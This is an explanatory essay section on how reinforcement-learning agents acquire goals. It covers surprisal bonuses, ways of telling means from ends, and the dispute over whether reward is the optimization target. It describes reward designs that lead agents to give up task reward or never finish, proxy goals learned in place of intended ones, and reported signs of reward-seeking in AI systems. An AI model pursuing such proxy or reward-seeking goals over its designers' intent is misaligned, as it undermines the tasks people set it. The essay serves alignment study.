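Both agents pay for the extra doors in the first row, so an observer who saw only that case might think they had the same motive. The last row is the most informative because the extra doors there can't lead to anything new. An agent that pays for them isn't treating them as a means to a better room.

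A fixed reward could still produce the same behavior if it assigned 1.10 to standing in front of three doors. To rule that out, the observer can make the agent's choice predictable while leaving all three doors in place, for example by showing it a printed instruction that it must follow. An agent with the fixed reward would still give something up for the doors, but one with a surprisal bonus would not.

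Without this kind of intervention, an agent's means and ends can be impossible to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. They call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal. For example, if an agent has a goal for next week and can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will also appear to have a goal for tomorrow.

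Designers can also turn a means into an end by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. For example, most designers add a surprisal bonus to help an agent explore, but while the bonus is in the reward, the best policy gives up task reward to get it. In Yu and colleagues' chain of five nodes, the agent did better under the combined reward by never finishing.

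### Training rewards and learned goals

All of this treats the agent as if it maximised its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute about that assumption. Turner argues that it holds only under narrow conditions, and the writer gwern replies that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

One argument against the assumption is that a network can be trained by reward without containing any representation of it. In a policy-gradient algorithm, reward determines the size and direction of an update to the network, which makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely in future. If cans are the only red objects in an office, training a robot to collect cans also trains it to collect red objects, so the reward alone doesn't determine which goal the robot will learn.

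Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't resolve this objection. They typically require the agent to try every action in every state many times, which a robot in the real world can't do. Where they apply, they establish how the agent will behave in that environment, not what it represents as its goal. The opposing argument is most convincing for agents that plan by calculating the reward of possible futures and choosing the best, since these agents use reward as a target when they act.

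The difference matters for the surprisal bonus. A network that has learned to search with probability 0.731 may have learned only that number, since nothing needs to calculate the bonus after training stops. If an engineer then adds a second waiting button, an agent that replans with the bonus will lower its probability of searching to 0.576. The trained network might do the same, ignore the new button, or respond in some other way that depends on what else it has learned.

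Policy-dependent rewards also give an unusually clear example that supports Turner's side. The reward P(x)/π(x), discussed earlier, controls what a model learns even though training doesn't increase the model's expected reward.

The objection does not affect the mathematics in earlier sections. The softmax is still the best policy for reward plus surprisal, and a training process that reaches it will produce an agent that searches 73 per cent of the time, whatever the agent represents internally. The analysis of gradients also still predicts which behaviour training will favour. But we cannot infer that an agent wants entropy from the fact that training rewarded it for entropy. The same inference fails for fixed rewards, so the objection gives no reason to think that only agents with policy-dependent rewards have goals that differ from their training signal.

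The objection also doesn't show that trained agents never want reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear in AI systems, and argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible. To want a surprisal bonus, an agent would have to keep track of how likely its own actions were. It could instead learn something simpler that correlated with the bonus during training, such as avoiding dead ends. The three doors to the same room would help distinguish these two motivations, because an agent that had learned only to avoid dead ends would have no reason to give up anything for the two extra doors.
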